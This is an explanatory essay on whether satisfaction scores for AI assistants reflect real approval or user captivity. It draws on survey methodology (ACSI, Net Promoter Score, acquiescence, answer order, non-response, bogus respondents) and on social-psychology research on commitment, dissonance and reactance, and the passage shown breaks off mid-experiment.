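# Do satisfaction surveys of AI assistants measure approval or captivity?

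## What does a satisfaction score measure, and when is a user captive?

A satisfaction score summarises how content people say they are with a product they use or have used. Survey firms have gathered such scores on airlines, banks and phone companies for decades, and now also gather them on AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, which answer questions and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. A high score often reflects approval.

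Two people can give a product the same satisfaction score, one because they prefer it to every alternative and the other because they have no alternative and find it decent enough. The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which has surveyed US consumers since 1994, gave six AI platforms a combined score of 73 out of 100 in *Americans Are Split on AI* (2026). Energy utilities also scored 73, and many American households can buy electricity from only one company. Users of AI assistants can have limited choice too. An employer may have bought one assistant for all its staff, or the assistant may have been added to software the user already had. Someone who is free to stop using AI altogether may still find that colleagues who keep using it get more done.

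A user is captive if they can't leave a product, or if leaving would be worse for them than staying with a product they dislike. Whether a satisfaction score can reveal captivity depends first on the survey's questions.

### How the scores work

The simplest measure is a single question about how satisfied the customer is. YouGov's *How to measure customer satisfaction with market research* describes the usual way to report the answers, which is the percentage of customers who pick "satisfied" or "very satisfied". This loses information, because the score stays the same even if thirty customers in a hundred move from "very satisfied" to "satisfied".

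A net satisfaction score is the percentage of satisfied respondents minus the percentage of dissatisfied ones. YouGov, a polling company, uses one for AI brands in Britain, and Sellers (2026), in *Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?*, gives ChatGPT's score among current and former users as 46.0. People easily misread this as 46 per cent satisfied. A score of 46 could mean that 60 per cent are satisfied, 14 per cent dissatisfied and 26 per cent neither, or that 73 per cent are satisfied and 27 per cent dissatisfied. *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* (TechRadar, 2026), an article on the same survey, says the figures don't show how satisfaction depends on whether a tool is already to hand, like Siri, or one that people must seek out.

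The Net Promoter Score, which Fred Reichheld of the consultancy Bain introduced in *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, is also a subtraction. Customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the company to a friend or colleague. Bain's *Measuring Your Net Promoter Score* defines the score as the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 0 to 6. Answers of 7 and 8 fall in neither group, so the score is 0 if every user answers 8 and 100 if every user answers 9. Logan, Doneddu and colleagues object to this rigidity in *Behind Customer Satisfaction Metrics*. Reichheld also told companies to ask customers the main reason for their answer, as he recounts in Bain's *The Ultimate Question 2*. A reply like "it's what my office uses" would be a clue to captivity, but it wouldn't affect the score.

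The ACSI is more elaborate. Claes Fornell and colleagues at the University of Michigan built it to compare satisfaction across whole industries, and it covers a customer's experience to date, where many company surveys cover the last purchase or support call. ACSI (2005) prints the questionnaire. Three questions make up the satisfaction score, each with answers from 1 to 10:

- how satisfied the customer is, considering all their experience with the product (from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied");
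- how far the product has fallen short of their expectations or exceeded them;
- how close the product comes to an ideal product of its kind, which the customer has to imagine.

The ACSI's researchers take a weighted average of the answers and stretch it onto a scale from 0 to 100:

score = (weighted average − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

The formula subtracts 1 from the average answer, divides by 9 (the distance from 1 to 10) and multiplies by 100, so an average of 1 scores 0 and an average of 10 scores 100. If the three questions count equally and customers' answers to them average 8, 7 and 7, the overall average is 7.33 and the score is about 70. The AI platforms' score of 73 corresponds to an average answer of about 7.6 out of 10.

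In practice the questions do not count equally. Proprietary software estimates the weights, according to ACSI's *The Science of Customer Satisfaction*. According to the 2005 report, the weights are meant to make the index correlate as strongly as possible with what customers say about buying again and tolerating price rises. Loyalty therefore influences the score, but only within limits. Answers of 8, 7 and 7, for example, give a score between 67 and 78 whatever the weights.

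Press coverage sometimes misdescribes how the score is calculated. SlashGear's *Not ChatGPT, Not Claude* (2026) describes each platform's total as the average of its marks on benchmarks such as complex task handling, accuracy and user interface. ACSI's *AI Platforms* (2026) lists those benchmarks in a separate table, and the score comes from three other questions. The mistake is easy to make because the eight benchmarks happen to average 73.25, which is close to the overall score.

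None of the three questions covers available alternatives. The one about an ideal product comes closest, but the ideal is not something a user can switch to. A user who could move to a decent rival today and a user who could not may both rate their assistant 7 out of 10 against that ideal. The ACSI does ask private companies' customers how likely they are to buy from the same company again, and how far it could raise its price, with competitors' prices unchanged, before they would switch. It uses the answers in a separate loyalty index. These answers don't establish whether a customer is captive either, since a person with no other supplier will also say that they expect to buy again.

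For most government agencies, the ACSI's designers replaced the questions on repurchase and price, which aren't relevant there, with questions about trust. They left the three satisfaction questions unchanged. The ACSI therefore scores a soft drink and a tax office the same way, although only the soft drink's buyers can easily switch to another brand.

For *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), YouGov asked people which AI tools they would consider using, and then which of those they liked or preferred using most. The second question compares competing tools, but only those the respondent would consider. YouGov reports this measure of preference separately from satisfaction.

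### Two standards of comparison

In 1959 the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed that people use one standard to judge how satisfied they are with a relationship and another to decide whether to stay in it. They are satisfied or disappointed depending on whether what they get is above or below their comparison level, which is what they have come to expect from their own past and from what similar people get. Whether they stay depends on their comparison level for alternatives, which is the best they could get elsewhere.

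Griffin, in *Social Exchange Theory of John Thibaut & Harold Kelley*, uses the example of clerical work. Someone who expects $8 an hour is pleased with $9 and feels exploited on $7. To predict whether they will quit, you need to know what other jobs are open to them, not just how they feel about the pay. Griffin notes that people do leave jobs they are happy in when a better one comes up.

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult wrote the theory out as formulas. In the notation of Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, lightly simplified, O is the value of the current relationship, A the value of the best alternative, and CL the comparison level:

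satisfaction with the current relationship = O − CL

appeal of the alternative = A − CL

Subtract the lower line from the upper one and CL disappears, leaving O − A. So, in this theory, expectations affect how content a person feels and have no bearing on whether they would do better to leave. A new rival works the other way round: it changes the case for leaving while satisfaction stays the same. (Whether real people's satisfaction is so indifferent to their alternatives is an empirical matter, and a disputed one.)

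Rusbult then added investments, meaning whatever a person has put into the relationship or tied to it and would lose by leaving. Commitment becomes O + I − A, where I is the size of the investment. She wrote that high investments and poor alternatives can "trap" a person in an unhappy relationship.

To test this, Rusbult had 171 students read a story and imagine themselves as its main character, whose partner has moved away and who has now met somebody new. The versions differed in how appealing the newcomer was, how far away the partner had moved and how long the couple had dated. The partner's father was also the character's employer, and in some versions the character would feel compelled to quit the job if they began dating the newcomer. Students reported more commitment when the newcomer was unappealing and when there was more to lose. With a nearby partner, a year of dating and an attractive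 newcomer, commitment averaged 15.79 on a scale from 3 to 27. It rose to 18.15 when the job was also at stake, even though the partner was no better. The numbers don't carry over to software because these were students role-playing a romance, but a similar mechanism plausibly keeps people using an assistant that comes tied to their email and documents.

Suppose a freelancer and an office worker use the same assistant. Each expected 5 units of value from it and gets 7, so they are equally satisfied and give it the same rating. The freelancer is free to leave, because switching to a rival worth 6 units takes no expense or effort. The office worker is captive, because the employer has blocked every other assistant and doing the work by hand is worth only 2 units.

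Suppose the provider then makes the assistant worse and its value drops to 4. Both users now get one point less than they expected, so their ratings fall, and a survey taken that day would find them equally unhappy. The freelancer leaves, but the office worker stays because 4 is still better than 2.

Those are the four cases. In the table, "alternative" means the best alternative after subtracting the cost of moving to it.

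| Case | How the values compare | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and free | Product and alternative both beat expectations | Stays while the product is the better of the two |
| Satisfied and captive | Product beats expectations, alternative falls short of them | Stays, and would stay even if the product became disappointing, so long as it beat the alternative |
| Dissatisfied and free | Product falls short of expectations, alternative beats the product | Leaves |
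| Dissatisfied and captive | Product falls short of expectations, alternative is worse still | Stays |

A satisfaction score can separate the top two rows from the bottom two, but it can't distinguish free users from captive ones within either pair. A high score therefore doesn't show which of the top two rows a user belongs in.

Banking offers some evidence that satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether customers stay. Battacharya, Hewett and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Predictive Value of Excess and Deficit Customer Patronization Intentions*, followed a panel of customers at 21 competing banks. They used each customer's satisfaction to predict how firmly that customer intended to stay, then examined the prediction errors. Some customers intended to stay more firmly than their satisfaction predicted. Follow-up studies traced this surplus partly to switching costs, though fondness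 for a brand can also produce it, and the researchers distinguish "elective" customers, who wish to stay, from "non-elective" ones, who are unable to switch. Other customers intended to stay less firmly than their satisfaction predicted, and this shortfall predicted who would change banks. The part of the intention explained by satisfaction did not significantly predict switching, but only 96 of the 1,279 observations involved a switch, so this null result warrants some caution.

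### What holds a user in place

Switching costs are the money, effort, data or relationships that a user loses by changing providers. Marketing researchers commonly sort them into procedural, financial and relational costs.

Procedural costs are the time and effort of switching. A user who has saved dozens of prompts and connected an assistant to a calendar and a file store must set all of it up again elsewhere. Financial costs are losses measurable in money, such as the ten months left on a prepaid annual subscription. Relational costs come from breaking a bond. Someone who has talked to the same assistant most evenings for a year may miss its manner, and a new one will have no record of those conversations.

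How to read a score depends on the type of switching cost. *New insights in the moderating effect of switching costs* repeats a distinction between financial and relational costs, which are mostly benefits the customer would lose by leaving, and procedural costs, which are burdens. A user who stays out of attachment to the assistant has a reason to rate it highly, but one who stays because moving the files would take a weekend may rate it highly or badly. Attachment also seems to be the stronger reason to stay. In *How procedural, financial and relational switching costs affect customer satisfaction*, Blut, Frennea and colleagues pooled 233 effects from more than 133,000 customers and found that relational costs had the strongest association with buying again.

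How people come to use a product is separate from whether they can leave it. The British consumer organisation Which? found that 34% of Copilot users had started using it in their personal lives because they had used it at work, and that 27% of Gemini users said it was the default in an app they were using. Many of these people could presumably switch assistants in a few minutes but may never have looked at another one.

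Rusbult counted solitude, as well as a new partner, among the alternatives to a relationship, and an AI user's alternatives likewise include using no assistant as well as switching to another. Brand-level captivity is being unable to leave one particular assistant for another, like the office worker above. Category-level captivity is being free to change assistants but unable to do without one. For example, a translator's clients might now set deadlines on the assumption that translators use AI. She can try a new assistant every month and settle on a favourite, but she can't stop using assistants without losing her clients. She lacks what economists call the outside option, the choice of taking none of the products. Her high rating for her favourite would be sincere, but she might still prefer a world in which nobody in her trade used any.

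People usually hope a high score shows endorsement, meaning approval that a user would keep if good alternatives were known, available and easy to adopt. Many users aren't in that situation, so asking how content they are now can't measure endorsement directly. A captive user may still endorse a product, since the office worker might have chosen the employer's assistant anyway. A satisfied user who is free to switch doesn't necessarily endorse the product, because people can't compare it with rivals they have never heard of. YouGov put awareness of Claude in Britain at 36.6%, against 92.7% for ChatGPT. Some users may even have come to like a product because the alternatives were out of reach, which philosophers call an adaptive preference, and that liking might not last once the alternatives became available.

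## How far do the form of the survey and the choice of respondents shift the score?

Even leaving aside whether people have alternatives, a survey can mismeasure how content they are. The wording of a question, the order of the answers and the presence of an interviewer all affect what people report, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. Most measurements of these effects come from hospitals and political polls, so the errors may not be the same size for AI assistants, though the mechanisms probably still apply.

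### Acquiescence

Many questionnaires present a statement, such as "This assistant is easy to use", and ask people whether they agree. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a survey statement whatever it says. Someone with a strong tendency to acquiesce might agree that an assistant is easy to use and, in another survey, that it is hard to use. If every statement is favourable, acquiescence raises the score.

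One proposed reason people agree with survey statements is politeness, since in conversation people tend to go along with a remark unless they have a reason to object. Another is deference to an interviewer who seems to have higher status. Low effort could produce the same answers without any wish to please. According to *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, people automatically accept a statement as they take it in and need a second step to reject it. A tired or bored respondent may skip that step.

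Researchers can measure acquiescence by reversing the statement. In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,200 patients in Nigeria to hear either favourable statements, such as that the health facility was clean, or unfavourable ones, such as that it was dirty. Agreeing that it was clean and disagreeing that it was dirty both counted as satisfaction. Satisfaction was 95% with favourable statements and 87% with unfavourable ones. The two figures would have been about equal if patients had responded only to the content.

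In the World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them*, Evans reports that satisfaction fell significantly on 10 of the 11 items. For example, 88% agreed that laboratory fees were reasonable, but only 69% disagreed that they were too expensive. Some of that 19-point gap may arise because the two statements aren't exact opposites. A patient can find a fee slightly unreasonable without calling it too expensive.

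The political scientists Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, use a simple model to separate people's views from their acquiescence. Applied to satisfaction, it looks like this:

score with favourable statements = true score + acquiescence

score with unfavourable statements = true score − acquiescence

If acquiescence shifts the two scores equally in opposite directions, their average is the true score and half the gap between them is the effect of acquiescence. For the Nigerian patients, this gives a true score of 91% and an acquiescence effect of 4 points. Hill and Roberts acknowledge that the assumption of equal shifts is untested.

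Researchers asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories, using an original and a reversed version of each. For 52 of them, belief in the original claim appeared more common when people expressed it by agreeing with the original than by disagreeing with the reversal. For example, measured belief that the FBI director had alerted Congress on 28 October 2016 to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server was 64% with the original wording and 22% with the reversed one. This tendency to agree, known as acquiescence, also appeared in surveys that paid people for correct answers.

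However, these questions encourage guessing. Few people remember what the FBI director did on a given day, and Hill and Roberts suggest that respondents may agree when they don't know what to say. The bias was generally larger in China, where many of the questions were about a foreign country. Someone who has used an assistant for months has less need to guess whether they like it.

The quality of the respondents matters too. Hill and Roberts originally reported more acquiescence among people with less education. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, traced this to a coding error. The survey platform had recorded "none of the above" as −3105 for 14 of the 2,055 respondents in one survey, and the analysis treated that number as an amount of education. Without those 14 people, the pattern reversed, and respondents with postgraduate degrees appeared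 to acquiesce most. Hill and Roberts issued a correction.

The new pattern contradicted decades of research, so Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment on two panels in August 2025. The pattern reappeared on Lucid, the online marketplace that had supplied the original respondents, but not on a panel with a better record for quality. They concluded that it came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had presumably claimed degrees they didn't have. Acquiescence still appeared on both panels, with an average gap between original and reversed statements of about 12 points on Lucid and 5 on the better panel.

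### Why some experiments find no acquiescence

Survey designers can ask "How satisfied are you?", with answers from "not at all" to "extremely", instead of asking people to agree or disagree with a statement. Researchers call this an item-specific question, and it is also easier to answer. Someone who is fairly satisfied might agree with the statement "I am extremely satisfied" because "fairly" is close to "extremely", or disagree because it falls short.

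In *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) found 20 experiments that compared agree-disagree questions with item-specific ones. Eight of these examined acquiescence. Four found more of it with agree-disagree questions, and four found no difference or an inconsistent one. On validity, or how well a question measures what it is meant to, three experiments favoured item-specific questions, six found no consistent difference and none favoured agree-disagree questions. Dykema and colleagues recommend item-specific questions for most purposes, though their count hardly suggests that agree-disagree surveys are worthless.

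Some direct comparisons show no acquiescence. In one, 200 IBM employees rated a car-insurance website they had recently used, half by agreeing or disagreeing with statements and half by answering item-specific questions. Twelve of 14 comparisons between the formats showed no significant difference. In the other two, on efficiency and reliability, people gave lower ratings when responding to statements, whereas acquiescence would have raised them. With only 100 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

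Aletras, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran a Greek hospital trial twice as large, reported in *Patient Satisfaction Measurement*. They randomly gave 400 patients either an agree-disagree questionnaire or an item-specific one covering the same 18 points. They then compared how many patients chose the two most favourable answers on each point. The results differed significantly on eight points, with more favourable answers to the agree-disagree version on three and to the item-specific version on five. Format clearly mattered, since average ratings of the wait for a bed and of the nurses' instructions differed by roughly 0.7 to 1.2 on a five-point scale, but neither format consistently produced higher ratings.

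These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the experiments test different things. Reversing a statement changes little except what agreement means. Replacing it with an item-specific question changes the wording and all the answer options, which can move a rating up or down. If these changes move some ratings by a whole point out of five, they could easily hide an acquiescence effect of a few percentage points.

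The setting may also matter. The Greek patients filled in their questionnaires privately and put them in a sealed ballot box, so they had nobody to defer to. Interviewers are common in Nigerian health surveys. Ope, Wasan and colleagues (2025) found that 27 of the 37 quantitative studies they reviewed in *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria* used interviewers. An interviewer can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hill and Roberts found acquiescence in online surveys.

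Education and culture may also affect acquiescence. *Clusters of cultures* cites research finding more acquiescence among older and less educated people, and more in Greece, Italy and Spain than in Germany, France and England. This makes the Greek result more striking, although most of the patients in the trial had been to university or college. Cruz and colleagues found no link between acquiescence and education on the better of their two panels.

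Acquiescence seems to be a real but modest problem for satisfaction scores. A gap of 5 to 8 points between favourable and reversed statements implies that favourable statements inflate a score by about 3 or 4 points. That would matter in a close ranking, but it couldn't make a widely disliked product look popular. Acquiescence also has little effect on the best-known scores, because the ACSI's satisfaction questions and the recommendation question behind the Net Promoter Score are already item-specific. It is more likely to inflate the results when an employer asks staff whether they agree that "the assistant makes me more productive".

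### The order of the answers

Item-specific questions have their own weakness, because people favour answers near the top of a list. In *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* (2019), Smyth, Israel and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier studies covering 150 questions. Average ratings were higher when the favourable end of the scale came first, by 3.2% to 16.7% of the scale's length. That is between about a fifth of a point and slightly over one point on a seven-point scale, and would be 3 to 17 points on a score from 0 to 100, like the ACSI's. Some other studies found no significant effect.

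Smyth and colleagues then ran their own experiment on eight satisfaction questions in four surveys, mostly of people who had used public advice services or nature courses in Florida. They varied whether the question mentioned "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" first and whether the list of answers began with "very satisfied" or "very dissatisfied". The order of the answers affected all eight questions, and average satisfaction was significantly higher on seven of them when "very satisfied" came first. The wording order in the question made little difference to the averages.

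Two habits probably explain why an option attracts more answers at the top of the list. Some people stop at the first answer that seems acceptable, so a satisfied person reading down from the top may settle for "very satisfied" before considering "somewhat satisfied". Others assume that the best answer comes first and tick the top box without reading it. The second habit would explain why "very dissatisfied" attracted more answers when it was at the top, and some of the people who ticked it were probably quite happy.

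A fixed answer order affects every brand in the same survey, so it should have a limited effect on a ranking of assistants. It is a bigger problem when comparing scores from surveys that list the answers in different orders. A company could gain several points by reversing the order of its answers, with no change in what its users think.

### Courtesy and fear

Patients may also rate a hospital higher than they think it deserves, out of kindness to the staff or fear of them. Ope and colleagues suggest that women in Nigerian maternity surveys may want to please their carers, or may worry about how an honest answer could affect their future treatment. *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, a study of Syrians using mental health services, suggests that where services are few, people who depend on one may hesitate to criticise it in case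 they lose access.

Reversed statements don't solve this problem. A patient who is afraid to offend the clinic will agree that it is clean and disagree that it is dirty. Both answers overstate satisfaction, and so does their average. The 91% calculated above for Nigeria could therefore be too high.

There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect. In Paraguay, according to the World Bank article, asking patients at home a few days after their visit, rather than at the clinic, reduced reported satisfaction by 40%. Patients may have been more candid away from the staff, but by then they also knew whether the treatment had worked, and the relief of having seen a doctor had worn off.

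*A Social Network Approach to the Estimation of Perceived Quality* compared direct questions about people's own satisfaction with a cancer hospital to the network scale-up method, which estimates how common something is from what people report about others they know. The network method gave a rate of dissatisfaction about 20 times higher. The direct rate was very low, so this need not mean that most patients were unhappy. The network estimate also has errors, because people don't know everything about their acquaintances and may hear more from those who complain. Still, a twentyfold difference is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits the idea that patients hold back criticism when they speak for themselves. List experiments, which hide each person's answer, are another way to encourage honesty.

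Someone rating ChatGPT for a polling company is probably less inclined to be polite than a hospital patient who worries about offending a nurse, and has little reason to fear that OpenAI will cut them off. Staff could be more inclined to give polite ratings when their employer asks about an assistant that senior managers chose and paid for, particularly if they doubt that the survey is anonymous.

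### Who replies

Non-response bias is the error that occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. If satisfied people are more likely to reply, the average answer will be too high even if every reply is honest.

Perneger, Peytremann-Bridevaux and Combescure (2020), in *Patient satisfaction and survey response in 717 hospital surveys in Switzerland*, studied surveys conducted by 164 Swiss hospitals between 2011 and 2015. Of the 350,972 patients contacted, 47.3% replied. Surveys with higher satisfaction also tended to have higher response rates. The correlation was 0.61, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, but there was no correlation among the five large university hospitals.

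Perneger and colleagues didn't know how satisfied the patients who hadn't replied were, so they estimated it. They assumed that patients with the same level of satisfaction were equally likely to reply at every hospital. For example, if four patients gave a score of 8 and the chance of replying at that level was 40%, then ten patients felt that way and six of them didn't reply. The researchers looked for the chances of replying, one for each level of satisfaction, that best reproduced the number of patients each hospital had contacted.

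The estimated chance of replying was about 70% for patients with the highest satisfaction score and about 20% for those with scores between 3 and 7. The least satisfied patients were only slightly more likely to reply than this middle group.

In an invented example, two hospitals each contact 100 patients, who would all score their care either 10 or 5. Replies come from 70% of those who would give a 10 and 20% of those who would give a 5.

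| | Better hospital | Worse hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would give a 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Patients who would give a 5 | 10 | 50 |
| True average | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Replies giving a 10 | 63 | 35 |
| Replies giving a 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Average of the replies | 9.8 | 8.9 |

The better hospital gains about a third of a point and the worse one gains 1.4, so a difference of two points shrinks to about one. The real hospitals' scores were much closer together, but Perneger and colleagues found the same pattern. Every hospital's score was too high, and the lowest-scoring hospitals gained the most. The ranking hardly changed, and the observed and corrected scores had a correlation of 0.98.

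*A demonstration of the impact of response bias* (2002) used a simulation to reach a similar result for family doctors and general internists. Non-response inflated satisfaction scores overall, and most for the doctors with the least satisfied patients. In *It takes patience and persistence to get negative feedback about patients’ experiences* (2014), Barron, West and colleagues compared patients who replied before and after a reminder in an English survey of nearly 70,000 people, and found that later replies tended to be more critical. The Swiss hospitals sent no reminders, which may have made their bias worse.

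Happy patients may reply out of gratitude. Perneger and colleagues also consider whether agreeable people tend both to give high ratings and to return their forms, but they doubt that the share of agreeable patients differs enough between hospitals to explain the pattern.

An AI company that emails its users a feedback form faces much the same problem as the hospitals. A pollster who asks an existing panel about many brands is probably less exposed to it, because panel members often agree to take part before they know which products they will rate.

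### Bogus respondents

Many online panels are opt-in, meaning anyone can sign up and collect a small reward for each survey. Some people, known as bogus respondents, click through as many surveys as they can without trying to answer truthfully.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew Research Center report published in August, Mercer (2026) tested how common bogus respondents are. The November 2024 survey had 11,114 respondents from the same Lucid marketplace whose respondents had misled Hill and Roberts, and it included four trap questions to which the honest answer was virtually certain to be no. Ten per cent of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% claimed to use Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had invented. In all, 18% failed at least one trap question.

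Bogus respondents can look like satisfied customers. In Pew's sample, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of which asked about uncommon characteristics. When Pew asked what politicians should know about the respondent's own situation, 2% replied with stock praise that would suit a shop review, such as "Good service". Across 13 questions, an answer was also 7 points more popular on average when it came first on the screen. Removing respondents who had failed a trap question cut this to 3 points, so a good part of the order effect in cheap online surveys may come from people who aren't really reading.

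The Fizzypress result is a particular problem for satisfaction surveys of little-known AI assistants, because false users could badly distort their scores. If an unscreened survey of 1,000 people included 30 real users of an assistant and another 60 people (6%) who falsely claimed to use it, two-thirds of its ratings would come from people who had never opened it. If a more popular assistant had 600 real users in the survey, the same 60 false users would supply only about a tenth of its ratings and might barely affect its score.

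Screening helps, but no method Pew tried fixed the problem completely. Trap questions reduced the share of people answering yes to 10 or more questions from 7% to 1%. Matching respondents to voter records raised that share to 12%, mainly because many honest people had declined to give their names and addresses. Cruz and colleagues also found traces of the spurious education pattern on Lucid, even among people who passed every attention check. Recruiting people at random, instead of letting them sign up, avoids most of the problem. In an earlier Pew study, only 1% to 2% of randomly recruited panel members answered yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, compared with 8% of opt-in respondents.

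### How captivity differs from survey error

All these errors can occur among people who are free to leave. A freelancer who could change assistants tomorrow may still tick the first answer listed, or ignore the survey because the product is just all right. Researchers can reduce these errors by asking direct questions, varying the order of the answers, letting people reply in private, sending reminders and recruiting at random.

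Captivity would remain a problem even if they did all of that perfectly. Suppose the office worker whose employer has blocked every other assistant gives the permitted one 7 out of 10 in a private, well-designed survey. The score may accurately report how content she is, but the lack of alternatives may already have affected that contentment, for instance by lowering her expectations or leading her to like what she has. Her dependence can also cause a reporting error if she is afraid to criticise her employer's choice. A promise of anonymity could help with that fear, but it would not change a liking that she sincerely holds.

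Captivity can also change who is available to answer. Survey firms can follow up with people who ignore a questionnaire, but a survey of current users excludes those who have already left. Many of the unhappiest users will therefore be missing if leaving is easy, but if it is hard they can still be surveyed, and their low ratings count towards the average.

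## Does having no alternative make people report more satisfaction or less?

When an employer blocks every assistant but one, staff could rate the remaining one higher or lower as a result. Some people will come to accept it, while others will resent losing a choice they used to have. Psychologists have run experiments on both reactions for decades, though with photographs, speed limits and tuition fees rather than software. Unhappy users who can't switch also stay in the survey, and the size of that effect can be calculated.

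### Liking what you can't change

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught black-and-white photography to 64 Harvard students. Each student took 12 pictures that meant something to them, made large prints of two, and then had to give one away, supposedly to the project's headquarters in England. The experimenter told some students that their choice was final. The experimenter told others that they could swap the prints over the next few days, and promised to phone them to check before posting anything.

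Twenty-five of the students, after exclusions, rated how much they preferred one print to the other on a scale from 1 to 17, before giving one up and again some days later. Their preference for the print they had kept grew more if they couldn't swap it than if they could. Only one student swapped, and Gilbert and Ebert excluded that student. The gap between the groups was about the same a week later, when nobody could swap any more, although it then fell just short of statistical significance. Other students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

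Students in this experiment knew in advance whether their choice was final, so those with no second chance may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment, in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose either their third- or fourth-ranked poster to take home. They learned only after choosing whether they could exchange it during the next month. Among the 29 who ranked the posters again 15 minutes later, the chosen poster had risen by about 0.7 of a place if the choice was final but hadn't risen if exchanges were allowed. When the researchers described both versions to another group, most said they would rather be in the one that allowed exchanges.

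Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people first try to change what they don't like, and look for what is good about it only when that fails. A buyer who can still return a small sports car keeps asking whether it is too cramped, while one who can't return it pays more attention to how well it drives.

According to *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility: An Empirical Overview* (2016), earlier studies consistently found that people were less satisfied with decisions they could reverse, and regretted them more. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found the same when people chose based on quality, but they question whether it holds when people choose based on taste. People probably judge an assistant on both, since they care about right answers and its manner.

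The students in these experiments all chose their own photograph or poster from options they had seen. Staff who are given an AI assistant without a choice may also look for its good side, but these experiments can't show that they will.

Lower expectations could raise ratings even among users who never come to like the product. The office worker from the earlier example expected 5 units of value from an assistant that now gives only 4. After a year, the worker may expect only 3, so the same 4 units would exceed expectations. This follows from Thibaut and Kelley's comparison levels, though how quickly expectations fall in practice is a separate question. The ACSI's question about expectations would measure the change directly.

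### Doubts about the classic experiments

A much older line of research seems to show people talking themselves into liking what they have. In experiments based on a 1956 design by the psychologist Jack Brehm, people rank a set of items, choose between two of them, and rank the set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that people were reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour.

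Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that spreading, where people rank a chosen item higher and a rejected one lower after choosing, can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Jane and John each rank one item seventh and another ninth out of fifteen. Jane then chooses the seventh item and John the ninth. First rankings are rough, and John's choice suggests that his first ranking was partly a mistake, or that he hardly cared which item he got. When he ranks the items again, the ninth will probably move up. The usual calculation counts that move as an effect of choosing, but the choice may only have revealed what John already liked.

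Some researchers excluded people like John, who made up about a quarter of participants on average. This creates a different bias, because the remaining group consists entirely of Janes, who really prefer the seventh item, while the control group, which never chose, still contains both Janes and Johns. Chen and Risen also tested their argument by having people do both rankings before choosing. The spreading still appeared, even though the choice came too late to have caused it.

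*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* challenges the mathematical proof behind the critique. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to avoid the flaw and concluded that choosing does change what people like.

The photograph and poster experiments mostly avoid this problem. Everybody in them made a choice, and Gilbert and Ebert randomly assigned people to a final or a changeable one, so any false spreading should have been about equal in the two groups. The rankings were rough, since 12 of the 29 students in the poster comparison had taken the poster they ranked lower, but these students were divided fairly evenly among the groups. A bigger worry is that each result comes from fewer than 30 people and only just reached significance.

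Another classic experimental design is more relevant to captivity because it varies how free people feel. Researchers get students to write in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees, telling some that they may refuse and simply instructing the others to write. Dissonance researchers long held that only the students told they may refuse should change their minds, since the others can blame the instructions. By that reasoning, employees who have to use a particular assistant have no need to talk themselves into liking it, so captive users should rationalise less than free ones.

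Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. For many of the students, they measured attitudes both in an earlier session and after the essay. Students who could refuse to write the essay moved towards the unpopular policy by 1.00 point on average, and students who were instructed to write it moved by 0.97. A third group, who wrote about other policies, moved by 0.47. Arguing for the policy therefore shifted attitudes by about half a point more than writing about other policies did, and feeling free to refuse made no detectable difference.

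It isn't clear why the essays worked. The students who argued against their own views felt more conflicted than the third group, as dissonance theory predicts, but those who felt worst ended up the least favourable to the policy. The students may have found some of their own arguments convincing. People who only use an assistant don't spend five minutes writing in its favour, though an employee who has to recommend it to clients might be in a similar position to the students. The instructed students weren't really captive either, since they rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. Still, the result removes a standard reason to expect that only free people rationalise.

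### Resenting a lost choice

Reactance is the urge to win back a freedom that somebody has removed or threatened, and it can make people want the forbidden thing more. In a 1966 experiment by Brehm and colleagues, people found a record much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. Blocking a rival assistant could similarly make it more attractive. The permitted assistant might then get lower ratings, particularly on a question like the ACSI's about how close the product comes to the ideal.

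One body of research predicts that people will defend a restriction, and another predicts that they will fight it. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the outcome depends on whether the restriction is certain. They told 76 students that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would.

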